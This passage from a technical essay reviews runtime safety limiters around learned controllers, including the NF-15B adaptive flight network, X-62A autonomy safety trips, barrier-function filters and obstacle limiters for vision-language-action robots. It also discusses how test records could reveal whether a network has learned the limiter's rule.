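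Larson, Burken and colleagues describe in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* how the limiter had to change. The original version checked quantities such as angle of attack, roll rate and acceleration against fixed limits, and returned control to the conventional controller when one went out of range. In a test with an artificial hardover in pitch, the limiter disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the response was also unacceptable, but the limiter never intervened because the lateral acceleration did not reach its limit. Like a fixed clamp on the car, this limiter did not account for what the machine would do after the intervention.

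Its replacement, the floating limiter, restricts the network's commands directly. It places a window around the current command, and the window slowly follows the command as it changes. Inside the window, the network can move the control surfaces as fast as the actuators allow. A hardover soon reaches the edge of the window and can then move only as fast as the window drifts. At that point the network stops learning. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional controller takes over. With this limiter, the pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

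Stopping the learning also protects against a network whose command exceeds its limit. While the limiter holds the command back, the aircraft's response no longer reflects the network's output, so the network would be adapting to errors that the limiter caused.

The engineers had trouble choosing the width of the window. A tight window is safe for an undamaged aircraft, which needs only small corrections, without blocking useful commands, but after a failure the network must issue large commands to do its job. They therefore used different settings before, during and after a failure. In a few simulations, the limiter still disengaged the network in mid-manoeuvre or almost as soon as the network was engaged. This happened with the most severe failures, where the network could have helped most. The engineers avoided the problem by using recorded inputs from human pilots, who compensated for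 the damage. Bosworth reports in *F-15 IFCS* that the only safety disengagements in the actual flights came from very aggressive pilot inputs, but gives no number.

In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the network did not consistently improve performance. Two pilots flew in formation while the flight computer simulated failures by holding one of the tail surfaces still, and they rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. With the network off, their ratings for fine tracking ranged from 3 to 5. With it on, pilot A gave 2 or 3. Pilot B gave 4 in pitch but 7 in roll for two of the three failures, because the aircraft tended to oscillate from side to side.

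The network failed to correct the oscillation because of a restriction on its learning, not because of the floating limiter. The engineers had also capped the network's weights and added dead zones that stopped it from learning from small errors. The roll errors during the oscillation all fell inside the dead zone. In a model of the aircraft, moving a single roll weight from −0.15 to its cap of −0.50 restored a normal response. A pitch weight did reach its cap in flight, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a higher cap might have improved pitch tracking. In this case, the restrictions on learning apparently reduced performance more than the floating limiter did.

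The network did better when the engineers made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth found in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that the network increased the stability margins, although its weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring. The engineers learned only by flying that the real aircraft was more stable than its model predicted. This error was on the safe side, and it made the simulated failure milder than intended.

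### The X-62A and its safety trips

The US Air Force has let machine-learning agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, including in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

According to The Air Current, the agents' safety cage was the aircraft's existing set of "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that every test flight therefore counted as low risk, no more dangerous than flying an ordinary F-16.

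The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said that the pilots never had to take control back from the agents (Overt Defense, *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building*, 2024). It is unclear from this how often the safety trips intervened automatically. The effect on performance is also unknown because Hefron, citing classification, would not say who won the dogfights (Air and Space Forces Magazine, *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*). DefenseScoop (2024) quotes the Defense Department as saying that the team developed methods to train and test the agents for compliance with flight-envelope and collision-avoidance rules. If that training worked, the agents would have stayed away from many of the limits by themselves.

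Singletary and colleagues tested a less abrupt limiter on the same aircraft. It computes how close the aircraft is to the edge of the recoverable set for a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. It then mixes the proposed action $a$ with the backup action $a_b$:

$$\tilde a=(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,a_b$$

Far from the edge, $\lambda$ is 0 and the proposal passes unchanged. As the aircraft approaches the edge, $\lambda$ rises to 1. The method needs neither an optimisation nor the slope of the barrier function, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft with many state variables. However, the method is not least restrictive, because it also changes some safe proposals near the edge. It can handle several limits together by using the smallest of their margins, provided that one backup manoeuvre satisfies them all.

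In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the limiter held every limit on g-force, altitude and position, separately and in combination, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. That is a demanding test, but the pilot wasn't a learned controller, so the flights provide no evidence about learning. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes the same approach as suitable for AI controllers. In simulation, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related limiter around a network trained by reinforcement learning to fly the X-62A.

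### A learned planner in city traffic

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) let a learned planner drive a real car through downtown San Francisco. They trained the planner on 300 hours of human driving. Before the car follows a decision from the planner, a rule-based fallback layer checks that the decision is physically possible and avoids collisions.

The design depends on the fallback rarely intervening. Vitelli and colleagues argue that purely rule-based planners handle common situations reasonably well but become too complex to reach human-level driving, whereas a learned planner improves with more data. If the fallback took over often, the car would drive much like the rule-based systems the network was meant to improve on. This is the first meaning of the warning in TR 5469, and it is why the intervention rate matters as much as the number of collisions in judging such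 a car.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models are networks that generate robot movements from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the sponge into the basket". A limiter for such a robot has to detect the hazards itself, because nobody knows in advance which objects will be on the table.

To prevent collisions, *VLSA* (2025) uses the images and the instruction to identify the relevant obstacles, then encloses them and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids. It applies a barrier function to the distance between the ellipsoids and corrects unsafe actions by projection.

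In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this limiter on a real robot arm with two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. In every run, an obstacle blocked the direct path. The ordinary training data had 200 demonstrations per task, all without obstacles. In a second data set, 150 of the 200 demonstrations varied the path, still without obstacles. In a third, 150 of the 200 showed several ways around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed its task.

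| Demonstrations and limiter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no limiter | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Ordinary, limiter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, limiter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Ways around obstacles, limiter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without the limiter, the robot hit the obstacle in every run, including those in which it completed the task. With the limiter, there were no collisions in the 240 runs in the table, so the true collision rate for obstacles like these is probably below about 1.2 per cent. But π0.5 with ordinary training completed only one run in twenty with the limiter on. The limiter pushed the arm into positions the demonstrations had not covered, and the model had not learned how to continue from there. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* reports the same problem and addresses it by keeping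 the robot on its planned path, but this does not help when that path is blocked.

Broader demonstrations solved much of the problem without changing the limiter. With only 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still completed the sponge task in 50 per cent of runs after training on varied paths and 60 per cent after training on ways around obstacles. Huang and colleagues explain the improvement with a short proof. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ that in the new ones, and $p_{\mathbb S}$ that of the states the robot visits with the limiter on. If $p_\nu$ is closer to $p_{\mathbb S}$ than $p_0$ is, then adding any share $\beta$ of new demonstrations brings the training data closer too:

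$$\mathrm{TV}\big((1-\beta)\,p_0+\beta\,p_\nu,\ p_{\mathbb S}\big)<\mathrm{TV}(p_0,\,p_{\mathbb S})$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two distributions. The proof treats $p_{\mathbb S}$ as fixed, although retraining changes where the robot goes. It also doesn't show that data closer to $p_{\mathbb S}$ will make the robot succeed, so the main evidence for the method is the experiment.

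Better demonstrations did not make the limiter unnecessary. On the sponge task with the limiter off, π0.5 avoided the obstacle in 80 per cent of runs after training on varied paths and 65 per cent after training on ways around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50 and 35 per cent. With the limiter on, they stayed at 100 per cent. However, the limiter's ellipsoid covers only the gripper end of the arm, so the constraint doesn't keep the elbow away from obstacles. The limiter also can't protect against an object that the vision system fails to find.

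Other hazards can't be measured as a distance between shapes. For example, a robot should not carry a cup of water over a laptop, even if it touches nothing. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier work that applies barrier functions to such semantic constraints without changing the robot's policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) instead learns the safety margin from a network's internal summary of the camera images. In its test on a real arm, the robot always lifted a bag and spilled it when it had no limiter. A limiter that switched to a safe policy prevented most of the lifting but hardly let the robot move the bag. The learned barrier function removed only the unsafe part of each action, and the robot slid the bag along the table.

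This limiter worked well only when its training data included actions from the policy it would filter. That weakens one of the main arguments for a cage, which is that a proof about the limiter holds whatever the network does. Anyone who retrains the robot's policy may also have to retrain and retest the limiter.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends Hamilton–Jacobi reachability so that one learned limiter can enforce different written rules. It also tests eleven vision-language models on judging whether a robot has failed. In this approach, a network determines the failure set $\mathcal F$, which an engineer would otherwise specify. If the network misinterprets the rule or the image, the limiter will guard against the wrong failures, even if the reachability calculation is perfect.

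### What field records can show about mimicry

The F-15 flights provide some direct evidence that the limits did not cancel the network's effect. Pilots flew the damaged aircraft both with and without the network, and they noticed a difference. Pilot A described a more responsive aircraft in one test, and pilot B found a new oscillation. In roll, the pilots might have been better off without the network's effect.

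Huang and colleagues' experiment rules out copying for a different reason. The robot learned only from human demonstrations, never from the limiter's actions. Its failures with ordinary training are closer to the case where the limiter decides too much, since the arm stayed safe but rarely did anything useful.

The X-62A record is much harder to interpret. If a pilot never has to take over, the agent may fly well, it may have learned to stop just short of each limit, or the test plan may have avoided the limits. Distinguishing these explanations would require the intervention rate, the size of the corrections, and results from runs with the limiter off or with a trivial controller replacing the network. Companies and air forces rarely publish any of these.

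Engineers can get this evidence from a simulator, without flying an aircraft with its limiter off. Larson and colleagues found that their simulator closely matched the F-15's recorded flights, and they used it to study hardovers with the floating limiter on and off. Engineers could also run the on/off tests of Hamilton and colleagues in a simulator. They can replace the network with another controller even in flight. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned flight test, includes tests of the collision-avoidance and geofence limiters with a scripted controller as well as with the network.

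Ordinary operating logs could also help if they record both the proposed and the executed action. For each recorded state, an engineer can calculate the limiter's boundary and measure how far the proposed action was from it. If the proposed actions follow the boundary as it moves from state to state, the network has probably learned the limiter's rule.
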